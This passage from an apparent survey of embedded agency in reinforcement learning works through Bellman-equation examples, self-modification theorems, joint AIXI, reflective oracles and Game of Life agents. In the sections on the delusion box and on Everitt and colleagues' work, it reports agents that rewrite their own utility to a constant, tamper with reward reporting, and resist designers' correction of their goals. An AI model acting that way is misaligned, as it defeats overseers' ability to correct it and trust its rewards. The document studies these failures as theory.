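The Bellman equation gives the blow a value of 0 + 0.9 × V(hungry) = 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. The true return is 0, because after the blow the animal only rests and never gets another reward. The error is harmless when the animal is hungry, since eating has a higher value of 5.26. When the animal is sated, the equation gives every action a value of 4.74, so destroying the policy ranks equal to resting for a moment.

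The problem gets much worse if the blow also shakes loose a nut, with a reward signal of 0.6. In the model, the animal can then go on knocking its head against the rock at every step, and this plan has a value of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. That is more than 5.26, so the plan is the best policy in the model, although the animal would actually get 0.6 and nothing after that.

The function p(s′, r | s, a) is accurate throughout. After the blow, the animal is hungry and gets the reward signal that the function predicts. The error arises when the equation uses V(hungry), the return from making the best decisions from then on, because nothing is left to make those decisions. The model represents an intact hungry animal and a ruined one by the same state, since the state describes the environment and the damage is to the agent.

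The redrawn loop can represent a broken leg, by contrast, because muscles and bones belong to the internal environment. The internal part of the state can include "leg broken", and the value of that state will reflect how little the animal can do in it. The loop can represent injury to every part of the organism except the RL agent. The error is therefore characteristic of a Cartesian interface, in which a fully functional agent is always there to make the next decision, however bad things get on the environment's side.

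A designer could patch the example by adding a state called "stunned", in which every decision has the same effect as resting. The model would then give the blow its correct value of 0. The patch describes damage to the agent as an environment that has stopped responding to it. This is often good enough, but the designer has to know in advance which events cause the damage. If a blow could change the policy in many different ways, the state would also have to record the resulting policy.

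With the patch, whether the animal protects itself depends on where the designer puts the zero on the reward scale. In the original model, we can subtract 1 from every reward signal without changing any decision, because this lowers every return by 10. Being hungry is then worth −4.74. In the patched model, a stunned animal receives no signals, which still counts as 0. The blow now gives a reward of −1 and ends all further losses, so its value is −1. This makes it the best choice for a sated animal, because any other decision also gives −1 and lets the losses continue. A hungry animal does slightly better to eat first and take the blow at the next step, which is worth 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9.

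### Could the animal learn to avoid the blow?

An agent can't learn from permanent damage to its learner, because the learner that would record the lesson no longer exists. It can sometimes learn from reversible damage. Ring and Orseau describe a "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 at every step on which its program is still the original one. They put it in an environment where one of its two actions deletes the program for a single step, after which the environment restores it. Once the agent has enough evidence that its world works this way, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

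The survival agent can learn this because it observes its own program and so can see the deletion. The hungry animal doesn't observe its own program. Suppose the blow stuns it for five steps, after which its memory and policy return intact. If its learner has no record of the gap, it records that the animal was hungry, hit its head, got 0 and was hungry again. Q-learning then moves the estimate towards 4.74, however many times this happens. The true value is 0.9⁶ × 5.26 = 2.80, because the next meal comes five steps later.

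To learn the right value, the animal would need some sign of the lost time, such as a clock or a much emptier stomach, a learning rule that used that sign, and a memory of what it did just before the gap.

A commenter on *Failures of an embodied AIXI* doubts that a self-modifying agent would get that far. The commenter considers connecting the output of AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, to its own source code. AIXItl would start with no good model of self-modification, so it would very probably replace itself with something useless. The commenter sees the same difficulty for any agent that starts without detailed information about its environment.

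In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) treat an agent's memory as part of the environment, so the environment can modify it. They show that in some environments only truly random behaviour is then optimal, whereas an ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy.

### Agents that choose their next policy

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, examined whether several agents modelled on AIXI would choose to rewrite themselves if they could, in environments that could read the agent's program but not write to it. Their main test was the "Simpleton Gambit". As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, an agent is offered an extremely high reward, more than it could get any other way, if it modifies itself so that it can only ever take one default action. An agent that maximises utility should accept a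 genuine offer. If it accepts a false one, it is left with very little and can no longer do anything about it.

Orseau and Ring's agents became "mortal" in the sense that they could change their code so that it no longer pursued their utility. In the companion paper on the delusion box, the environment could also write to the code. That paper considers a special case where the agent's program can be only the original or a "simpleton" that gets no reward. The optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent, because the delusion box already supplies the highest possible reward at every step and the agent only has to survive and keep using it.

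*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves more general results. In its model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The paper compares three ways of calculating an action's value, which differ in which utility function evaluates the future and which policy is assumed to choose future actions. The last two columns of the table apply these definitions to the hungry animal, with a utility of 1 for each meal it eats while hungry.

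| Agent | Judges the future by | Assumes future decisions come from | Blow to the head, while sated | Eating while setting its utility to a constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have | Its present policy | 4.74 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have | 0 | As little as 1 |

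The hedonistic agent changes its goal to one that everything satisfies. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. It enters one that always returns 1, so it no longer has any reason to try to win at chess.

The ignorant agent values eating at 5.26 whether or not it also rewrites its goal, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent declines the rewrite because it sees that a constant utility would leave it no reason to eat again. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will act equally well by its original utility function. The proof takes the switches one at a time. Switching to a policy that acted worse in some situation the agent might meet would lower expected utility, so an optimal policy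 would not do it. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to it.

Everitt and colleagues write that agents with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant, and the RL agent in the redrawn loop fits that description. Like the ignorant agent, it values the blow at 4.74 because its equation assumes that the present policy will still be making the decisions. The lever, by contrast, changes a signal from the environment. Everitt and colleagues do not count this as self-modification, and their theorem does not protect against it. A realistic chess player would refuse to change its own goal, but it might still tamper with the program that reports who has won.

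They don't count ordinary learning as self-modification either, because they define a policy as a function from the agent's whole history to its next action. A Q-learner's table changes as it learns, but its response to each possible history stays the same, so it follows a single policy throughout. Only a change from outside the learning rule, like the blow, gives it a new policy.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent behaves well almost by definition. But it will resist if its designers find a mistake in its utility function and want to correct it. If its designers expect its utility function to change as it learns, it will want to stop learning. It may also turn itself into an agent that doesn't explore, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the same basic argument that an agent would keep its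 utility function because it judges any change by the function it has now.

The theorem also rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that the agent knows which of its actions modify it and how, which the hungry animal does not know about the rock. The second is that the agent's observations depend only on what it does in the world, not on how it has modified itself. This rules out an environment that responds to what is inside the agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) keeps the second assumption for agents that are less than perfectly rational.

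### Fixed senses and a fixed list of decisions

The lever, the delusion box and the blow all leave the interface unchanged. The delusion box changes what the agent observes, but only from one permitted observation to another. In an MDP, the designer lists the possible states and decisions before the agent takes its first step, and the agent's actions cannot add to either.

Real agents often improve their senses and limbs. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes an agent by four maps, which determine what it observes, how it interprets the observation, what it decides, and what its action does to the environment. Its examples of improving each map are cleaning a camera lens or getting a periscope, acquiring more memory, searching further ahead in chess, and building an extra arm.

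A partially observable MDP can represent some of these changes. Its hidden state can include whether a lens is dirty, so that cleaning the lens makes later observations more informative. It can also include an extra arm if the designer lists the arm's movements from the start and gives them no effect until the arm exists. The designer can't do this for an arm that nobody foresaw. The Boxes agent's Q-table has a column for each of its six actions. A seventh action would need 1,296 more entries, and a new sensor with two possible readings would double the table. None of the agent's actions can enlarge the table, so someone outside the grid would have to do it.

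The RL agent in the redrawn loop has well-defined input and output channels, so it fails Demski and Garrabrant's first test for an embedded agent. The figure's extra channels, for sensations and actions, lie between two parts of the environment.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* accepts that such boundaries belong to our descriptions and not to the world. Perhaps little would change if an agent discovered this about itself, since people went on acting after they learned that they were made of atoms. But the agent might also start to see becoming a different kind of agent as one of its possible actions.

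### One decision in two places

The interface also assumes that each decision enters the world at one point. This fails if the environment contains a copy of the agent.

Put two exact copies of an animal at two feeding machines. Each copy can take one unit of food for itself, or give three units to the other copy. These are the amounts that a copy receives:

| | Other copy gives | Other copy takes |
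|---|---|---|
| This copy gives | 3 | 0 |
| This copy takes | 4 | 1 |

If we model one copy as the agent, the other is part of its environment. If the other copy gives with probability q, giving is worth 3q and taking is worth 1 + 3q, so taking is always better by 1. But the two copies have the same program and the same experiences, so they always do the same thing. Each therefore gets 3 if they give and only 1 if they take. This is the twin prisoner's dilemma, and philosophers still disagree about what a copy should do. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, whether you control one copy or both depends on where you draw the boundary around yourself.

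What the copies learn by trial and error depends on how they explore. If both use the same random numbers, each learns that giving brings 3 and taking brings 1, and they end up giving. If their random numbers are independent, each learns that taking always adds 1, and they end up taking. The function p(s′, r | s, a) for one copy would have to differ between the two cases, although the feeding machines and the animals are the same. The cases differ in how the agent makes its decisions, which the function does not describe.

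A predictor causes similar trouble without any copy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who will not steal. Suppose the job is worth 10 and the goods are worth 5. The agent occasionally acts at random in order to learn, and the interviewer can't foresee a random theft. So when the agent happens to steal, it gets both the job and the goods, and learns that stealing is worth 15. If it then adopts stealing as its policy, the interviewer sees this in the code and does not hire it, so it gets nothing. The agent's policy affects the world through the interviewer's inspection as well as through its actions, but the interface provides only for the actions. Everitt and colleagues' second assumption also rules out this kind of case.

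If the predictor announces its prediction, an agent that always does the opposite makes an accurate announcement impossible. But if the agent would fulfil any one of several predictions after hearing it, the predictor can control what the agent does by choosing which one to announce.

### Reasoning about itself and improving itself

Demski and Garrabrant also expect an embedded agent to be able to reason about and improve itself. The redrawn loop allows a little of this, since Barto lets an RL agent adjust its own processing parameters. But although the model can include an action that changes the agent, it can't calculate the value of that change, as the ignorant agent's 4.74 shows.

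Giving an agent knowledge of itself does not automatically help. In another version of the choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, Demski and Garrabrant's agent knows its own source code and searches for proofs about each choice's outcome. It takes the five if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money, and otherwise it takes the ten.

If the agent could prove the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", it would take the five. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the ten. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a statement is provable if we can prove that a proof of it would make it true. So an agent that searches for long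 enough finds the proof and takes the five.

Self-improvement leads to related problems. The Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2013 result by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff about agents that build successors on a similar principle. Such an agent must first prove that its successor's logic is consistent. Because of Löb's theorem and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can do this only if the successor's logic is weaker than its own, so each successor in a line would have a weaker logic than the one before.

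*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* replies that the universe can hold only a finite amount of information, so agents can reason about it without the infinite sets these theorems depend on. An agent with limited memory and time might still fail to find the proofs it needs.

Recent self-improving systems test their changes instead. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents coding agents that modify themselves, and argues that comparative evidence makes a modification more likely to fix a fault. To check this, it simulates an agent as a string of bits. Each bit is either right or wrong, and stands for a capability or design choice in the agent's scaffold, the program code around its language model. The agent can't inspect the bits, so it has to infer its faults from its results on a set of tasks. It passes a task only if every bit the task requires is right. If 20 of its 100 bits are wrong and a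 task depends on three bits picked independently at random, the agent has a 51% chance of passing. Repairing ten of the wrong bits raises the chance to 73%.

Unlike the hungry animal, these agents can change the code that makes their decisions and find out whether the change helped. Their actions can therefore alter part of the learner, but they can't alter the critic's scoring. Each task in the simulation requires a fixed set of bits, and none of the bits that an agent can change affects which ones are required.

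## Models that place the agent inside its environment

The ordinary model failed in the blow-to-the-head example because its state did not include the animal's learner. Between 2012 and 2025, researchers proposed several models that include the learner in the environment's state, or at least in what the agent tries to predict. Most of them start from the mathematics of AIXI or of computation in general. Each model needs a definition of "choosing" that works for an agent that is part of its environment.

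### A program on the environment's tape

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, build their model in two stages. In the first, "space embedding", the environment stores the agent's code and memory. At each time step, the agent runs its current program and proposes a next one. The environment reads the proposal and returns the agent's actual next program, which may differ from the one proposed. A separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the program, so the agent's computation takes no time.

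This step already limits what any agent can achieve. An environment that reads code can give one program a reward of 0 at every step and every other program a reward of 1. Such an environment exists for each program, so for every RL agent there is an environment where another agent does better in the long run. A Cartesian environment can't do this, because it can't distinguish programs that send the same actions across the interface.

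The second step, "space-time embedding", removes the separate machine. The environment now runs the agent too, so the agent gets only as much computation as the environment provides. Let π₁ be the agent's starting program, and π₂, π₃ and so on the contents of the agent's part of the environment at later steps. The value of a history of programs is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

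The sum runs over everything πₜ could be, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces it. The utility u lies between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ, which say how much each step counts, add up to 1. The optimal agent is the starting program with the highest value among all those of at most l bits:

π* = argmax over π₁ of V(π₁)

The Bellman equation for an optimal policy takes a maximum at every step. Orseau and Ring's equation takes only one, before the first step. After that, the process is closed, like the combination of state and memory described earlier, and contains no decisions. Orseau and Ring accept this, writing that only the processes that define the initial program, such as programmers, exercise "genuine choice". But the programmers are also part of the environment, so their choice results from its initial conditions.

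This equation values the blow correctly. In the version where the nut is worth 0.6, the ordinary model gave the blow a value of 6. With the same discounting, a starting program that eats whenever it is hungry is worth 5.26. One that goes for the rock is worth only 0.6, because after it gets the nut, the environment turns it into a program that only rests. (Scaling the weights to add up to 1 would divide both values by 10.) The damage is one of the changes from π₁ to π₂ that ρ describes, so it doesn't require a special state. The utility function does have to depend on meals, which the model allows because πₜ can stand for the whole environment after the first step.

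Orseau and Ring also describe an agent in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The agent starts as a square of cells. Its utility is 1 at each step while a particular pattern, its "heart", remains intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so a good agent has to avoid them. A ten-by-ten square has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible starting states, and the optimal agent is the one whose heart survives longest on average. The agent need not represent this goal anywhere in its cells. The heart may drift away from the original square, and the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may soon disappear.

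Someone outside the model must still supply the utility function, the weights, the length limit and ρ, which is in effect a theory of the universe. Orseau and Ring say that we know far too little about ρ. They also don't specify how an embedded agent should reason. When an agent calculates the consequences of its actions, the calculation affects the environment, so the problem refers to itself. Instead, they score every starting program and pick the best one, which will reason about itself only as far as that helps.

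*New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naive design allows the agent to put off an important task forever. Suppose the task is to press a button once. If the agent can prove that its next version will make sure somebody presses the button, it has no need to press it now, and the next version can reason the same way.

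Wyeth and Hutter say space-time embedding seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. Orseau and Ring themselves concede that their model may be a step backward for narrow AI, because it hides the loop of actions and observations and so makes an agent's actions harder to reason about.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter examine a much smaller change. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return its percepts (observations and rewards). In "joint AIXI", the hypotheses are programs that write out the entire history, with actions and percepts alternating, so the same laws have to explain both. To plan, joint AIXI computes the probability of a percept given an action by conditioning, the same division that gave Emmy 0/0 with her two banknotes. Here the denominator is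 never zero, because every finite history has some program that prints it.

Joint AIXI conditions on its own actions, so it treats them as evidence about which program is running. Suppose only two programs remain, with equal weight. The first makes the agent go left with probability 0.9 and then gives a reward whichever way it went. The second makes it go left with probability 0.1 and never gives a reward. Ordinary AIXI learns nothing from its own choice, so it assigns probability 0.5 to a reward either way. Joint AIXI assigns probability 0.9 to a reward if it goes left and 0.1 if it goes right. It therefore goes left, although going left doesn't cause the reward in either program. Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning evidential.

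Joint AIXI still isn't one of its own hypotheses, because its planning is harder to compute than any program among them. This makes it hard to guarantee anything about the actions in its history, so Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses those actions.

The negative result uses about the simplest environment possible, with two actions, 0 and 1, and a reward that always equals the action. Yet for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint predictor assigns to the whole run of rewards falls towards zero as the run gets longer. Ordinary AIXI's predictor avoids this problem because one of its hypotheses describes this environment exactly and predicts every reward perfectly. The probability the predictor assigns to the run therefore can't fall below that hypothesis's starting weight.

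The positive result depends on normalisation. Some programs stop writing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalisation rescales them to add up to 1, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled joint predictor learns any deterministic environment that continues forever, whatever actions the adversary selects. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

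The negative result shows more about the predictor than about the agent. The harmful sequence of actions cannot be computable, whereas the best policy in the copying environment, choosing 1 every time, is trivially computable. If joint AIXI followed that policy from the start, its predictor would soon learn the pattern. Wyeth and Hutter note that the agent may never produce the harmful sequence, and they don't know whether it behaves well in reasonable environments.

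Joint AIXI thus includes the agent's actions in the world it models, but leaves the procedure that selects them outside. Actions and percepts also still alternate through the usual channels.

### Keeping self-prediction consistent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* tries to include the real agent among the agent's hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a probability distribution over complete histories of actions and percepts. The true universe combines the agent's policy with everything else, including any other agents trying to predict it. Like joint AIXI, the agent updates its beliefs on its actions as well as its percepts. If it gives the true universe positive weight at the start, its predictions converge to the true probabilities, including those of its own actions, even if the other agents are still learning.

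The agent's list of possible universes must include the true one, which is hard to ensure because the requirement is circular. The agent acts on predictions that average over all the universes on the list. If the true universe is missing and we add it, the predictions change, so the agent behaves differently and the universe we added is no longer the true one. The list therefore has to contain, from the start, universes with agents that use that same list.

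The paper meets this requirement with an oracle, an imaginary device that any program may query. A query contains a history and a number p, and the oracle returns whether the next bit will be 1 with a probability greater than p. That probability comes from a predictor that averages over all programs with access to the same oracle. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

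The random answers prevent contradictions, as an example with a closely related device, the reflective oracle, shows. A program queries the oracle about whether it is more than 50% likely to output 1, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so either definite answer is wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability is exactly 50%. This avoids the problem raised earlier by an agent that always defies an announced prediction, because the oracle does not have to give a fixed answer.

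*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a consistent oracle exists for each of a broad class of prior beliefs, though it may not be unique. A program can query the oracle repeatedly to find a probability to any desired precision. Each query halves the range of possible values, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth. The proof requires a limit on how many queries a program can make before each bit it outputs, so these agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles have no such limit, but they can assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish running.

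#### Two ways to choose

The paper defines choice in more than one way. A full planner ignores its predictions about its own future actions and looks for the best policy from now on. A one-step planner picks the best action now, assuming its later actions will match its predictions.

The two planners value the blow to the head very differently. Suppose an agent is almost certain that a blow would leave it able only to rest. To value the blow, the full planner considers eating afterwards. In the universes where the blow does its damage, the agent never eats again. Eating would therefore be evidence that it lives in one of the few universes where the blow is harmless, and it can conclude that it would go on eating as usual. Its value for the blow would then be close to the 4.74 that the ordinary Bellman equation gave. The one-step planner predicts that it will only rest, so it values the blow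 at about 0. The more steps a planner looks ahead before relying on its self-prediction, the closer its value comes to the full planner's mistaken one.

An agent can correctly predict its own ruin and still ignore that prediction when choosing what to do. The full planner makes the same error as Everitt and colleagues' "ignorant" agent.

#### Beliefs about roads not taken

The full planner also needs every action to have a positive probability after every history, or else the 0/0 returns. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. Emmy could then compare the five-dollar bill with the ten, but she might compare them badly. For instance, she might believe that if she ever takes the ten, she must be living in a universe that will never pay her again. She would then take the five every time, and everything she saw would fit her predictions. The paper proves that every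 deterministic policy looks optimal under some set of beliefs. The convergence result covers what an agent sees, so it doesn't cover the results of actions the agent never takes.

Treating actions as evidence has a clearer benefit when an agent meets its copy. With the feeding machines from earlier, each animal can take one unit of food for itself or give the other animal three. Let α be the weight an agent gives to universes in which the other animal always makes the same choice as the agent. In the remaining universes, the other animal gives with some fixed probability. If neither kind of universe makes either action more likely, the agent expects 3α − 1 more units from giving than from taking, so it gives whenever α is above one third.

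An ordinary agent could do the same if it believed that the other machine mirrored its choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that we can always construct a decoupled agent that behaves just like the embedded one. The argument for the embedded version is that its beliefs are better justified. A universe with two copies of one program takes less code to describe than a universe with two unrelated programs, so a prior that favours short programs will favour universes with similar agents.

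This equivalence also shows how much of the Cartesian picture remains. The agent's beliefs are embedded much more fully than its interface. The designer still fixes the sets of actions and percepts, and the true universe is still a policy and an environment interacting in turns. A universe can stop producing output, which the paper treats as the end of both the universe and the agent, but nothing in the model can open a new channel between agent and environment. The agent also has unlimited computing power and an oracle that no physical machine could fully implement.

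### An automaton made of cells

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) starts with an environment with no agent in it. The environment's state assigns a symbol to each of infinitely many positions, and one fixed rule updates them all. The environment must be universal, meaning it can run any algorithm, and local, meaning the same small rule updates every position based only on nearby ones. The Game of Life meets both conditions.

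To predict a single cell in the Game of Life one step ahead, we need to know the cell and its eight neighbours. To predict it two steps ahead, we need the 24 cells around it, because the neighbours' own neighbours now matter. Lewandowski and colleagues call the surrounding cells the region's boundary. For a ten-by-ten block of 100 cells, the boundary grows quickly with the number of steps:

| Steps ahead | Cells in the boundary |
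|---|---|
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 96 |
| 10 | 800 |
| 100 | 44,000 |

An embedded automaton consists of three regions and two functions. The region Θ holds its memory, X its input and Y its output. Both functions take the input and memory; π computes the output and u computes the new memory. In reinforcement learning terms, Θ holds the learner's parameters, π is its policy and u is its learning rule. The environment's rule carries out both functions. The input may include a reward, but need not.

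Nothing so far guarantees that X is the only way into the memory. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore state a condition. Write bᵏ(Θ) for the boundary of the memory over k steps. If there is some k for which

bᵏ(Θ) = X

then the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory acting on a partially observable Markov decision process. The condition requires the input region to be exactly the set of cells that can affect the memory within k steps. When it holds, the old memory and the input determine the new memory completely, so u leaves nothing out.

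This condition is demanding because an automaton may need many steps of the environment to process one input, and the table shows how fast the boundary grows. If a 100-cell memory took 100 steps to update, its input region would have to contain 44,000 cells. The definition also covers every possible state of the grid, so a cell counts toward the boundary even if nothing harmful ever comes from its direction. A wall of cells that reliably stopped gliders would not make the boundary smaller.

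The resulting decision process also differs from the usual kind because its hidden state is the state of the whole grid, including Θ. The grid already determines what the automaton will output, so "choice" here describes part of a process that runs by itself. We can still work out the effect of a different output by changing the cells in Y and running the rule forward, but we would be making that change from outside the grid.

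### A limit that comes from being inside

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an automaton's capacity is at most the number of states its memory can be in. Ten cells of memory allow 1,024 states, so if the input never changed, an automaton with ten cells would start repeating itself within 1,024 updates. The environment has no such limit, so there are patterns of input and output that the automaton can't produce. The automaton also has a minimum size, which prevents it from reading or writing arbitrarily small details, and it may run more slowly than the world around it. In earlier models with a limited agent, such as the Foraging bird, a designer imposed the limit. Here the limit follows from the agent being a finite part of an infinite grid, so making the agent larger doesn't remove it.

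They also propose a goal that makes use of this limit, called "interactivity". It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour from scratch, minus the length of the shortest program that produces it given the agent's past behaviour. If the first program takes 1,000 bits and the second takes 300, interactivity is 700 bits. The score is close to zero for an agent that always does the same thing, because its behaviour is simple, and for one that acts at random, because its past behaviour doesn't help shorten the program. The highest score an automaton can reach rises with its capacity, and an agent that stops learning scores less than it could.

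Nobody can calculate these program lengths in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues used prediction errors instead in an experiment. An agent with no external environment observed only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. One predictor of its behaviour kept learning while a copy stayed frozen, and the agent tried to act so that the frozen copy made much larger errors than the learning one.

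Deep linear policy networks, whose layers only add and multiply by weights, kept their interactivity up and produced wave-like patterns of action that changed slowly. In deep nonlinear policy networks, which used the ReLU function to set negative values to zero, interactivity collapsed and the actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot.

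This finding is evidence about learning methods more than about embedding. The networks ran as ordinary programs with an outside training loop, and Lewandowski and colleagues say they aren't suggesting that anyone build an agent in the Game of Life. The networks had at most four layers, but training extended ten steps ahead, which gave the calculation an effective depth of 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability may partly explain why the nonlinear networks failed.

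Interactivity could also serve as an intrinsic reward that encourages exploration. Lewandowski and colleagues add that researchers developed many intrinsic rewards for agents whose size is not limited relative to their environment, so these rewards may not suit a much smaller agent.

### Derived and assumed interfaces

Demski and Garrabrant's four features separate these models from one another.

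| Feature of an embedded agent | Orseau and Ring | Joint AIXI | *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* | Lewandowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed input and output channels | Yes | No | No | Depends on the dynamics |
| Smaller than its environment | Yes, at the start | No | No | Yes |
| Reasons about itself | Only if the best program does | Predicts its actions | Predicts its actions consistently | Can predict its behaviour |
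| Made of the same parts as its environment | Yes | Only in its hypotheses | Yes, if programs can use the oracle | Yes |

The first row contrasts most sharply with the internal environment. Barto, Singh and colleagues assumed the RL agent's interface and then described what lies on the other side of it, so no fact about the organism could show that the interface was missing.

Lewandowski and colleagues begin with the dynamics and then ask whether a region of the world has an interface. Suppose an animal's memory is a block of cells and its input is only the cells that carry signals about hunger and food. If a blow can reach the memory through other cells, the input X is smaller than the boundary, so the condition fails and the theorem no longer justifies treating the animal as a policy acting on a decision process. We could instead count every cell in the boundary as input. The function u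 would then cover injury as well as learning, because both are changes to the memory that come from the boundary. The interface would be exact, but it would no longer look much like a channel for states and rewards.

We can also use the Game of Life to test the redrawn loop, in which no arrow runs from the external environment to the RL agent. We can picture the learner as a block of cells and the internal environment as a band around it, with the skin as the band's outer edge. An effect can travel at most one cell per step, so if the band is ten cells wide, nothing outside the skin can affect the learner within ten steps. The missing arrow is therefore correct for a learner that updates at least every ten steps. If the learner takes eleven steps to update, cells just outside the skin can affect it within a single update. Those cells are then part of the boundary, and the figure needs an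 arrow from the external environment to the agent.

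## When a fixed boundary does no harm

In the Game of Life, a learner does have an interface if it updates fast enough behind a wide enough band of cells. Many programs are in a similar position, and for them the standard agent-environment model leaves out nothing important.

### Games

In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike considers the dualistic model accurate for programs that play chess, Go or video games. No legal chess move alters the program that makes it. A program that loses an Atari game starts again, so it can't make a permanent mistake. A robot that drives off a cliff, by contrast, may never be able to use what it has just learned. The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of memory. A neural network with 33 weights of 32 bits each holds more than that, so a program can easily be larger than the game it plays.

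The model is accurate because of how the program is connected to the game. If a bug let some sequence of joystick moves overwrite the network's weights, the same game with the same rewards would need a different model.

Keeping a fixed boundary also has practical advantages. Standard methods can compute an optimal policy for any finite MDP, whereas ranking even two programs in Orseau and Ring's space-time model requires a theory of the whole universe. Leike kept the dualistic model partly because decision theory without it was still underdeveloped in 2016.

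### A useful fiction

Some AI alignment researchers defend the boundary as a useful fiction. They agree that there is no line in nature between agents and environments. But we have to say which system we mean before we can say what it is optimising. Without any boundary, we could only ask what the whole universe is optimising. For example, "It is trying to keep the room at 20°C" may be a good description of a thermostat and boiler together, but it describes the boiler alone poorly, because the boiler burns gas whenever a switch closes.

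A boundary also lets us imagine the same system in different surroundings, which matters because we can infer little about a system's goal from its behaviour in one environment. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward function of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. We could learn more about the thermostat's goal by moving it to a colder house, but we would need a boundary to know which parts to move.

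Demski and Garrabrant accept part of this. When we compare how different agents would do on a decision problem, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and they call that division "most of the work". A person describing the problem can make it from outside, but an agent in Emmy's position can't.

The useful-fiction defence therefore supports drawing a boundary and looking for where it breaks. It doesn't show that any particular boundary is accurate.

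### Moving a pre-processor

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, examines what changes when that boundary moves. Programs that play Atari games often shrink the screen image before their neural network receives it. We can count the shrinking as part of either the environment or the agent. The program plays the same way in both cases, but the states differ, and Q*, the best achievable return for each state and action, generally differs too.

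*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) takes the first option and treats a camera as a part of the environment that the designer chooses.

Suppose a game has one step and one action. The screen is red or green with equal probability, and the reward is 1 for red and 0 for green. A pre-processor turns both colours into the same grey. If the pre-processor is part of the agent, the game has two states, with Q*(red) = 1 and Q*(green) = 0. If it is part of the environment, the game has one state, with Q*(grey) = 0.5. The learner can't tell the colours apart, so it predicts 0.5 every time.

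Jiang uses an example with this structure to show that standard theory can give one learner two different guarantees. The theory promises that

expected reward ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here v* is the best possible expected reward, which is 0.5. C measures how well the data covers the available actions, and is 1 when there is only one action. ε is the error from limited data, which we can set to 0. ε_approx is the average squared difference between Q* and the closest function the learner can represent. With the pre-processor in the environment, ε_approx is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. With the pre-processor in the agent, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 for both colours, so ε_approx is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is uninformative because the game has no negative rewards.

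A second action can change v* as well. Suppose "left" wins on red and "right" wins on green. An agent that sees colours can win every time, but one that sees grey wins half the time. Now suppose some earlier moves can raise the chance of red to 90%. The agent that sees grey should make those moves and then go left. An expert that sees colours wins anyway and has no reason to make them, so its demonstrations may not teach them to the other agent. Jiang proves that an expert's demonstrations can be completely useless to a learner that sees less.

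### An analysis that ignores the line

Jiang then shows how to analyse one algorithm, Fitted Q-Iteration, without these inconsistencies. The algorithm starts with a fixed set of recorded steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. It also has a fixed set of candidate functions for predicting return. It picks any candidate, f₁, and calculates a target for every recorded step:

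r + γ × max over a′ of f₁(s′, a′)

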